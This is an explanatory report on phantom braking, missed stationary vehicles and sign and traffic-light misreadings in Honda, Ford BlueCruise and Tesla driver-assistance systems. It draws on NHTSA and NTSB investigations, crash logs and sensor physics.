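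The larger investigation, into Hondas, started days after the one into Teslas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) listed 278 complaints and six alleged crashes among an estimated 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of an investigation, which may lead to a recall. The analysis, EA24002, covers CR-Vs from model years 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022. The public copy of the agency's summary leaves the total number of reports blank, but CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* gives it as 2,876, among about 3 million cars.

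A smaller investigation, EA25002, opened in January 2025 and covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Its text mentions two injury reports, but its table lists three, with eight people hurt.

In both cases, Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Honda and the owners could both be right. A car that brakes for a parked van on a bend may be working as programmed, and the manual may list bends among the system's limitations. But a customer's misunderstanding explains only why the braking was a surprise, not why the car braked.

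### The trial and the software update

Owners sued Honda in 2018, and by trial the case covered 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords in certain states. The class included more than 100,000 drivers, according to *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told* (Varona, 2026).

Honda conceded that CMBS was imperfect but argued that it still prevents rear-end collisions and that the owner's manuals described its limitations. According to *Honda wins phantom braking lawsuit trial*, an article on CarComplaints.com, the company also criticized the plaintiffs' conduct. One had sued Honda for not warning of the alleged defect, then sold the Accord to CarMax, a used car dealer, without mentioning the defect or the lawsuit. Others said they had stopped driving their cars, although they could have turned CMBS off with a button. These are fair points about the plaintiffs, but they don't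 explain why the cars braked.

On 31 March 2026, the jury rejected the contract claims from California and New York but could not agree on a claim under a California consumer protection law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). The verdict on the contract claims is weak evidence about how often CMBS brakes falsely.

Less than four months later, Honda offered new software for the same model years. The first version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a service bulletin dated 24 July, stated that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of "software programming issues". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers had misunderstood the system. A week later, the second version dropped the sentence about unexpected deceleration and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing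 when or how much the car slows down. The update covered CMBS, adaptive cruise control and a system that keeps the car from leaving the road.

The second description sounds like a change of threshold, but Honda has not published what it changed. If Honda raised the threshold, the cars may also be slower to brake in real emergencies, and owners have no way to check. According to *Product Update*, a notice to dealers (Blank, 2026), Honda was expected to begin contacting owners in late August.

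The update leaves out many of the cars under investigation, and it is not a recall. It excludes the basic LX version of the CR-V, the later CR-Vs and Accords in EA24002, and every car in EA25002. No NHTSA document closing either investigation has been found, so both were probably still open in early December 2026.

### Are false emergency stops more dangerous than Tesla's slowdowns?

Nissan had this problem before Honda. In 2019 NHTSA began investigating more than 550,000 Nissan Rogues after over 840 drivers complained that AEB had braked when nothing was in the way. Claims Journal reported 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan was already offering owners a free software update, and NHTSA wanted to determine whether it was enough.

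NHTSA's investigation *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. Volkswagen's reply, as NHTSA summarises it, is almost word for word the same as Honda's. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers heavy trucks made by Daimler, with 24 reported crashes, one of them fatal.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Vehicles with reports | Alleged crashes | Crashes per 100 vehicles with reports |
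|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 3,547 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 1.6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Nissan Rogue | over 550,000 | over 840 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Daimler heavy trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 6.9 |

The last column overstates the risk that false braking leads to a crash, because people are much more likely to report an event that ended in one. Most of these crashes are also allegations that NHTSA had not confirmed. The column is more useful for comparing the cases. If Tesla's reports had included crashes at the rate of the CR-V and Accord, there would have been about 58 crashes, and the difference from the actual number is too large to be due to chance.

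The most likely explanation for Tesla's low crash rate is that its slowdowns were milder than an emergency stop and easier to override. Tesla owners may also have been readier to report minor events, which would lower the rate of crashes per report even if the slowdowns were no safer. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations in its trucks are very short and reduce speed by about 5 mph. That would be gentler than the typical Tesla event, yet Daimler's trucks have the highest crash rate in the table. The few longer activations may cause the crashes, or truck operators may seldom report anything less than a crash.

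### Shadows, bridges, steel plates and bends

NHTSA has not published a cause for the false activations in Honda's cars, but its questions to Honda show what the investigators considered possible. *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) asked whether there was an overpass, a construction plate, debris or traffic cones at the scene of each incident. It also asked about misaligned sensors, interference from other cars' radars, and the false positive rate and ROC curve that Honda had designed for. Honda submitted its data on individual incidents as a confidential file in August 2024, so outsiders cannot check which of these factors contributed. Most of what follows is inference from how the sensors work.

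Many Tesla owners mentioned shadows, and Tesla's data showed some link between the braking and the removal of radar. One possible explanation is that a camera measures only light, so the edge of a dark shadow across a lane can resemble the edge of an object. A shadow returns no radar echo, so radar can provide a check on the camera that a car with only cameras lacks. But NHTSA did not conclude that shadows caused the braking. Shadows may have been present by coincidence, since people often drive in sunshine, or the camera may have misjudged the trees and bridges that cast them.

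Bridges are better documented, since both the NTSB and Ford name overpasses as a source of false detections. At long range, even a radar that measures height has only a small angle by which to tell a bridge from an obstacle on the road. If the underside of a bridge is 4.5 metres above the sensor, it is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal at 100 metres. At 20 metres it is nearly 13 degrees up and has probably left the radar beam, so the apparent obstacle would disappear before the car reached it and the brakes would release. This would fit the short activations that NHTSA describes in Daimler's trucks, although the agency has not linked those to bridges.

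A car can safely drive over a steel plate covering a roadworks trench, but a radar that cannot measure height has little information to distinguish the plate from the back of a car. The camera should help, unless it also misidentifies the dark rectangle as an obstacle. NHTSA's question to Honda suggests that investigators considered plates a serious possible cause of false activations, but no public finding shows how many they cause.

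The context error on a bend, where a car brakes for a van on the hard shoulder, happens because the system predicts the car's path wrongly. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, which is gentle enough for a fast road, a straight line from the front of the car drifts away from the lane by roughly the distance squared divided by twice the radius. At 60 metres ahead, that is 3,600 / 1,000 = 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane. The van can therefore be directly in front of the bonnet while the road leads safely past it. The system has to estimate the curve from the steering, the car's rotation and the lane markings, but the steering gives no sign of the bend until the driver has started to turn.

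A badly aimed sensor can make a car brake for a vehicle in the next lane, even on a straight road. A sideways error of one degree shifts an object's measured position by 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres, enough to place a car from the next lane halfway into the driver's own. An upward tilt would bring more bridges into the beam. If misalignment is a common cause, it would help explain why some owners report repeated false activations while others with the same model have none.

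Every car encounters shadows, bridges and bends, so these triggers alone cannot explain why some models receive more complaints than others. Among the Volkswagens NHTSA compared, the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reported false activations. The Daimler investigation offers a better comparison, because the company sold the same truck models, from the same years, with AEB systems of different makes. Three versions of Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while trucks with Wabco OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. NHTSA has not published how many real emergencies each system caught, so it is unclear whether OnGuard is a better system or just has a higher threshold for braking. Buyers of the two makes may also use their trucks differently.

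## Why do some systems miss what is directly ahead?

A high threshold for braking prevents some false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss real obstacles. A car standing still in a fast lane is one of the hardest obstacles to detect. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show how this can happen.

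### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane; the NTSB could not establish why. The road was straight, dry and lit. A driver could see the Honda from 1,300 feet away, a distance the Ford would cover in about 12 seconds. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid it.

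At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet Cruze had come up behind it 5 to 15 seconds earlier, by her estimate, at 65 to 70 mph and changed lanes just in time. She remembered no lights on it. An attentive driver could therefore avoid the Honda, but not easily.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the navigation screen to a charging station. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The system monitoring his eyes had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road in between for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time. Even a glance of 0.2 seconds resets the alert timer, so the system classed him as attentive and gave no further alert.

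The module that should have stored the camera and radar detections recorded nothing.

### Philadelphia: the log and the road

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius and killed the drivers of both cars, one standing outside and the other getting out.

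This time the module recorded the crash. It logs only the lead vehicle, meaning the one the software places ahead in the same lane. The table compares the NTSB's log data with the Elantra's actual distance, calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Time before impact | Actual distance to the Elantra, roughly | Lead vehicle in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.65 m to the right |
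| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.05 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 m, falling to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |

Two seconds before impact, the Ford's software was probably still tracking a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved into the next lane, while a nearer car was stationary in the Ford's lane.

The software may have detected the Elantra by then without choosing it as the lead vehicle. But from 1.6 seconds before impact, the log shows no lead vehicle. The module records this when the system detects nothing within 150 metres, and the Elantra was about 50 metres away.

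The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until shortly before the log begins. The shape of the road allowed a view of at least 524 feet, which the Ford would cover in about five seconds. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, so nobody knows how long the Ford's camera had a clear view of the Elantra.

The delay used up nearly all the distance available for braking. A car braking at 1 g from 71 mph needs about 55 metres to stop, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. The Ford was that far from the Elantra 1.7 seconds before impact, just as the Genesis disappeared from the log. Braking from 30 metres, where a person can recognise the Elantra in the saved camera picture, would have reduced the impact speed to just under 50 mph. By the time the Elantra entered the log, full braking would have slowed the Ford by only about 7 mph.

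Even late braking can save lives if it slows the car enough before impact. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. These figures would not have applied to the two drivers in Philadelphia, who did not have the protection of a closed car.

### Why radar software discounts stationary objects

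When a car travels at 72 mph, its radar measures a closing speed of 72 mph for every stationary object straight ahead, whether it is a stopped car, a sign gantry, a guardrail or a drain cover. A car ahead doing 50 mph in the same lane has a closing speed of only 22 mph. Because no stationary object closes at that speed, the software can accept even a fairly weak echo as a vehicle.

To distinguish a stopped car from roadside objects, the software must locate the source of the radar echo precisely. A lane 3.6 metres wide spans only about two degrees at 100 metres. A radar that cannot separate such small angles cannot show whether an object is in the lane or beside it. A simple remedy is to give stationary echoes little weight until the camera confirms them. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when radar alone detects a stationary vehicle.

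This filtering does little harm in ordinary traffic. Most cars that stop in a queue were moving when the sensors first detected them, and the software can keep tracking them as vehicles after they stop. The Ford's sensors had never registered the Elantra as moving, so the software had no record of motion to distinguish it from a bridge.

### How a camera judges closing speed

The camera that has to confirm the radar echo measures neither distance nor speed directly. Software can estimate the distance to a vehicle from its apparent size or from the point where its wheels meet the road. It can estimate the time to collision from how fast the image grows. A vehicle of width W at distance Z fills an angle θ of about W / Z. If the distance shrinks at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of W × v / Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth eliminates the width:

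θ / (rate of growth of θ) = Z / v = time to collision

The camera therefore does not have to measure the vehicle's size or distance. But the vehicle's image grows at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so it grows very slowly when the vehicle is far away.

Suppose a camera has 20 pixels per degree and the car is approaching a stationary vehicle 1.8 metres wide at 72 mph. At 100 metres, the vehicle is about 21 pixels wide in the image and grows by 0.7 of a pixel in a tenth of a second. A small error in locating its edges can hide that growth. At 30 metres, the vehicle is 69 pixels wide and grows by 8 pixels in a tenth of a second. That is easy to measure, but the collision is less than a second away. Neural networks usually learn to estimate distance and motion from examples instead of calculating them this way, but they rely on the same pixels.

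People also use this cue, which psychologists call looming. The NTSB considers it the main way the driver in San Antonio could have recognised that the Honda was not moving. In the dark, a camera may have only a pair of tail lights to measure, and Ford's manual warns of limited detection of vehicles "at night without tail lights".

### Hands off at speeds where the car may not brake

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of AEB, which combines radar and camera, to detect a vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these: a stationary car, high speed, darkness and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. A buyer would be unlikely to learn this from the owner's manual, which says the system detects moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it adds that darkness can reduce performance.

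Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Yet hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph, and the version that requires hands on the wheel works up to 113 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, Ford therefore lets drivers take their hands off the wheel even though the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle at night. The Mach-E had done well in official tests, but these used much lower speeds.

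That leaves the driver as the main safeguard, but the monitoring system did not ensure that either driver was watching the road. In Philadelphia, it recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, although its camera had photographed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar Mach-E and look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen.

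### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the Ford driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. In the San Antonio crash, it attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation and listed the system's failure and the Honda's position as contributing factors. The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the lane.

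In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. It attributed the crash to impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's failure to link speed control to BlueCruise in a way that would have prevented her from speeding.

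The NTSB did not list the missed detection among the causes of the Philadelphia crash, although the evidence for it is much stronger there than in San Antonio. It reasoned that the warning and AEB would have been more likely to help at the posted 45 mph. That is a fair basis for holding a drunk, speeding driver responsible, but it does not explain why the system did not log a car in its own lane until the car was about 13 metres away, on a clear night and with no sign of a blocked camera.

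NHTSA is responsible for determining whether BlueCruise has a safety defect. It opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

### Knowing when the camera cannot see

Both Fords crashed in clear weather. Glare, fog and dust cause a different problem, especially for a system that has only cameras, such as Tesla's FSD. A degradation detection system checks whether the cameras' view is still clear enough and alerts the driver if it is not. It has to detect the poor view, then determine whether to keep driving or hand over control, early enough for the driver to act.

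Recognising the poor view is difficult because an image of a road in fog can resemble an image of an empty road. Fog reduces the contrast of an object roughly exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3d / V)

Here V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 30 metres away keeps 41% of its contrast and a car 60 metres away keeps 17%. The lane markings just ahead still look normal, so the system can steer well even when a stopped car 100 metres away is almost invisible.

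In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a car travelling at 70 mph would reach an obstacle 3.2 seconds after it appears. Stopping under hard braking takes 61 metres, which leaves the driver 1.25 seconds to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. With that delay, the car would hit the obstacle at about 44 mph. An alert triggered only when the obstacle appears therefore comes too late. The system has to respond to the fog by alerting the driver or slowing the car before anything appears.

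### Tesla: from four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four of them had crashed with the system on after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of these crashes had killed a pedestrian.

When NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and moved to the next stage, it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

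Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, in which FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the software loses a car it was tracking, the earlier detection is a reason to slow down, because the car may still be there. If it never detected the car, only the poor view could have prompted it to slow down. NHTSA does not report how many crashes were of each type.

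Tesla had introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

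The next stage is an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 cars, including 2025 and 2026 models. In its opening document, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency extends its concern to the updated degradation detection and lists six more incidents for review.

The alleged defect has also narrowed. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and now it is a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla might be able to fix that with earlier alerts, without making FSD any better at detecting cars in fog.

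Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show how common the problem is. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several concern the threshold at which the system classifies visibility as too poor. NHTSA asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data Tesla used to train and test them.

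The agency also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had affected the rate of missed detections. The changes could have reduced false braking but made the system miss more real obstacles. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

In 2024 Tesla changed the alert that warns drivers when FSD's performance has deteriorated from red to yellow, and removed the chime. The agency has also asked Tesla why it did this and what studies it did on the effect on safety. A driver who is looking at a phone can hear a chime but will probably not notice a yellow message. Topka (2025), writing as director of NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned Tesla about a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

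In April 2025, Tesla told investors that its "direct photon-counting" technique eliminated the problem of glare. The name suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera's sensor, before image processing can wash out bright areas. This could help with glare unless the sensor itself is saturated. It would probably help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asked Tesla for test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that use the technique.

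In its fourth request, the agency asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title. The document could also be one engineer's argument for keeping radar, or a paper that considers that argument and rejects it.

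Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting, false braking and the individual crashes. No recall, closing document or public copy of the answers has been found, so the investigation was probably still open in early December 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case.

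### Are cameras enough?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks.

His first argument concerns disagreement between the sensors. When radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, software that follows the radar will sometimes brake for bridges, but software that always follows the camera gains nothing from the radar. The Philadelphia crash gives this argument some support, since the radar probably did detect the Elantra, very late, and the software assigned the detection a confidence of 0. Most of the crashes into emergency vehicles that prompted the Autopilot investigation also date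 from the years when Teslas still used radar, so an ordinary radar does not guarantee that a car will brake for a stopped vehicle.

The comparison with human drivers is sound for San Antonio, where the driver of the Cruze avoided the Honda using only her eyes. It is weaker for fog and glare, because people also crash when they cannot see. A camera system that matched human eyesight would have the same limitation.

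Radar is most useful in those conditions. If the vehicles that FSD lost or never detected were moving, even an ordinary radar should have detected them, because their closing speed would have differed from that of the background. If they were stationary, the radar software might have filtered them out, as Ford's may have done. NHTSA does not report whether they were moving.

Lidar would be more useful in a case like San Antonio or Philadelphia. On a clear night it can measure the shape and distance of a stopped car without waiting for the car's image to grow, although it also performs poorly in heavy fog. High-resolution radar could help with both fog and stopped cars. It works in fog, and it measures angles more finely, so the software has less need to discount stationary objects.

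Musk has accepted part of this, writing to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. He maintained that cameras alone were safer than cameras with ordinary radar. Electrek, which has long criticised Tesla's decision, responds that high-resolution radars have been available for years. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras. That warning fits the crashes that NHTSA is now investigating, but it does not show how many of them radar would have prevented.

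On this evidence, radar would probably have helped the Teslas in fog and dust more than it helped the Fords at night. A better test would compare similar cars with and without radar on the same kinds of road and in the same weather. Tesla may have the data, because it switched off the radar in cars already on the road. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation work it did in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 change. Tesla's answer was also due on 23 September.

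## What happens when a system recognises an object but misjudges its context?

A driver assistance system can read a 40 sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road. Radar or lidar might help a car detect a stopped vehicle in fog, but they do little to prevent this kind of error. Whether a sign applies to the car depends on the lane layout, any plate beneath the sign, the time of day, the type of vehicle and the driver's intended route.

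Engineers can train and test sign reading on small pictures cut out of camera images, because the cut-out contains everything needed to tell a 40 limit from a 60. But it doesn't show which traffic the sign applies to. A 40 sign on an exit ramp can look identical to one on the main road, with only the surroundings to distinguish them. Traffic lights are harder still, because a large junction may have a dozen lamps in view, some for traffic going straight on, some for turning traffic and some for the next junction.

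### A 40 sign at a motorway exit

Suppose a car is travelling at the 70 mph limit on a motorway, in the lane next to an exit lane. A 40 mph sign stands 60 metres ahead, on the far side of the exit lane. The camera detects the sign, and the software reads the number correctly.

The software then has to work out where the sign stands. With lanes 3.6 metres wide and a 3-metre shoulder, this sign is 8.4 metres to the side of the car's path. Where there is no exit lane, a sign for the main road would be about 4.8 metres to the side. Suppose the software estimates the distance from the sign's apparent size. Signs come in several sizes, and if this one is 90 cm across and the software assumes 60 cm, it places the sign 40 metres ahead. The sideways distance shrinks in proportion:

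8.4 × 40 / 60 = 5.6 metres

That is within a metre of where a main-road sign would stand. Tracking the sign over several frames can correct the mistake. In half a second of driving, the angle to the real sign grows from 8 to about 11 degrees, whereas the angle to a sign only 40 metres away would have grown to 13.

Next, the software has to link the sign to a lane. For this it needs the lane markings, which may be worn or hidden behind a lorry. An arrow or the word "exit" on the sign helps, if there is one. The map stores both limits, 70 for the motorway and 40 for the ramp, but an ordinary satellite position can be off by several metres, about the width of a lane, so the software cannot always determine which one to look up.

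Even if a system matches every sign to the correct lane, it still has to predict whether the car will leave the motorway, because only drivers who are leaving need to see the 40 limit. The indicator and the navigation route are clues, but many drivers take an exit without using either.

The software must also determine how long the limit lasts. If it wrongly adopts the 40 mph limit and the next sign is two miles away, a driver who keeps to 70 mph will see the wrong limit for nearly two minutes. If the cruise control follows the displayed limit, the car will slow to 40 mph while traffic behind it is still doing 70.

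### Limitations that Honda lists in its manual

Honda warns CR-V owners about several of these errors in the manual's pages on the *Traffic Sign Recognition System*. The display may show a limit that is too high or too low, or a sign that does not exist. Honda says this can happen when a sign near the driver's lane is meant for another lane, such as a speed limit where a side road joins the main road, when a signboard resembles a road sign in colour or shape, or when a lorry has a speed limit sticker on the back. In several European countries heavy vehicles display their own maximum speed this way, so a camera behind one may correctly read an 80 that applies only to the lorry.

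Honda's warnings are good evidence that these errors can happen, since the company had no reason to invent them, but they don't show how often the errors occur. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves, and a limitation that is very rare on most roads could still affect one owner every morning at the same junction.

Honda also lists supplementary signs about the weather, the time or the type of vehicle. These conditional limits are the hardest for a system to apply. A 20 limit outside a school may apply only from 7 to 9 a.m. on school days, so the software has to read the small print on the plate and check both the time and whether the school is open. EU approval rules exempt cars from much of this, on the assumption that a driver can read the plate.

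A driverless taxi has no such driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened the file in October to decide whether to investigate. The evidence so far is thin: the file lists one complaint, three social media reports and no crashes.

### The moon, a billboard and a truck full of traffic lights

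The best-known cases come from Tesla owners' videos of 2020 and 2021. In Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, a Model 3 travelling at more than 80 mph on a highway displays a continuous stream of traffic lights. The owner's follow-up video showed that the truck ahead was carrying real traffic lights, switched off. The software had recognised the lights correctly but treated them as part of the road instead of cargo. The stream probably appeared because the software assumes that traffic lights stand still, so it would have left each light where it first detected it and added another further along a moment later.

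The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes a 2021 video about a Tesla that displayed the moon as a yellow traffic light. The owner wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". Strictly, this was a false detection, because there was no traffic light. The moon looks about half a degree wide, as does a 30 cm lamp from 33 metres away. If the car drove 20 metres closer, the lamp would look two and a half times as wide, but the moon would look the same size.

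Business Insider collected more of these reports. One owner's car always stopped at the same place in the middle of a road, and a video shows a billboard there with a picture of a stop sign. Another car began to slow on a 40 mph road because of a Burger King sign, then carried on. Other owners reported that their cars had mistaken the sun for a red light.

| Case | Type of error | Evidence | How well attested |
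|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for a side road or another lane | Context error | Honda's manual | Well, but with no count |
| Speed limit sticker on a lorry | Context error | Honda's manual | Well, but with no count |
| Limit with a supplementary plate | Context error | Honda's manual, EU approval rules | Well, but with no count |
| Traffic lights on a truck | Context error | Two videos by the owner | Well for the display; braking unclear |
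| Stop sign pictured on a billboard | Context error | Owner's video and account of repeated stops | Fairly well |
| Burger King sign taken for a stop sign | False detection | Owner's video | Fairly well |
| Moon taken for an amber light | False detection | Owner's video | Fairly well for the display; the slowing rests on the owner's word |
| Sun taken for a red light | False detection | Owners' reports | Weakly |

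The press accounts do not mention any check of these videos against data from the cars, and Tesla has changed its software many times since. The videos are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it goes wrong today.

A simple check of closing speed could catch several of these errors. A car approaches a real roadside sign at its own speed. It approaches a sticker on a lorry only at the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, and it never gets noticeably closer to the moon. Software that ignored signs and lights with the wrong closing speed would reject the sticker and the moon. It would still accept the billboard and the exit sign, because they are also fixed to the ground.

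The check would also have a drawback, because some vehicles display signals that other drivers must obey. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its cars in December 2025 because they might drive past such buses. It had finished updating the software on 17 November, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

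### The investigation of traffic violations by FSD

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD breaks traffic law while driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the preliminary evaluation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla that has had FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. By then, the agency had reports of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Owner complaints described 44 of the incidents, and the rest came from the media and companies' crash reports under the Standing General Order.

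| Alleged behaviour | Owner complaints | Standing General Order reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or displaying the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one of these failures, so the rows overlap. In all six red-light cases reported under the Standing General Order, the Tesla collided with other vehicles in the intersection, and four of those crashes caused injuries.

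NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, states that the agency had 62 complaints, 14 Standing General Order reports and four media reports by 3 December. The letter also adds violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect but gives no count of them. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that a Tesla with FSD on drove onto a railway line in Pennsylvania in June 2025. A freight train hit the car several minutes after the driver and passengers had got out. The article does not say whether the software mistook the track for a road.

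NHTSA holds the driver responsible for obeying traffic law at Level 2, so it is asking whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for anyone to supervise. Some of the cars apparently stopped completely at a red light and then set off. If a car sets off at a gentle 2 m/s² and the driver takes two seconds to react, the car will be moving at 9 mph by the time the driver brakes and will have travelled 4 metres, which may be far enough to reach crossing traffic.

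According to Sina, the case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026, with no recall. It was probably still open on 2 December, since none of the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list of that date is an upgrade of it and no closing document has been found.

### Why a red-light case is so hard to attribute

A car can run a red light because the software missed or misread the light, because it linked the car's lane to the wrong light, or because the planning software went ahead despite a correct reading. A witness or a dashcam would record the same thing each time. Telling these failures apart takes data from inside the car:

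| Failure | What the software's data should contain just before the car goes |
|---|---|
| Missed or misread light | No light, or the wrong colour, for the lamp that governs the lane |
| Wrong lane | The right colours for all the lamps, with the lane linked to the wrong one |
| Planning error | A red light for the correct lane, together with a plan to go |

The driver's display gives only partial evidence of what the software got wrong. If it shows red as the car pulls away, the software probably detected a red light, but it may have been one for the next lane. If it shows green, the software may have misread the car's own light or correctly read one meant for other traffic. NHTSA's count doesn't help to separate these cases because it combines cars that failed to stop with cars that displayed the wrong signal.

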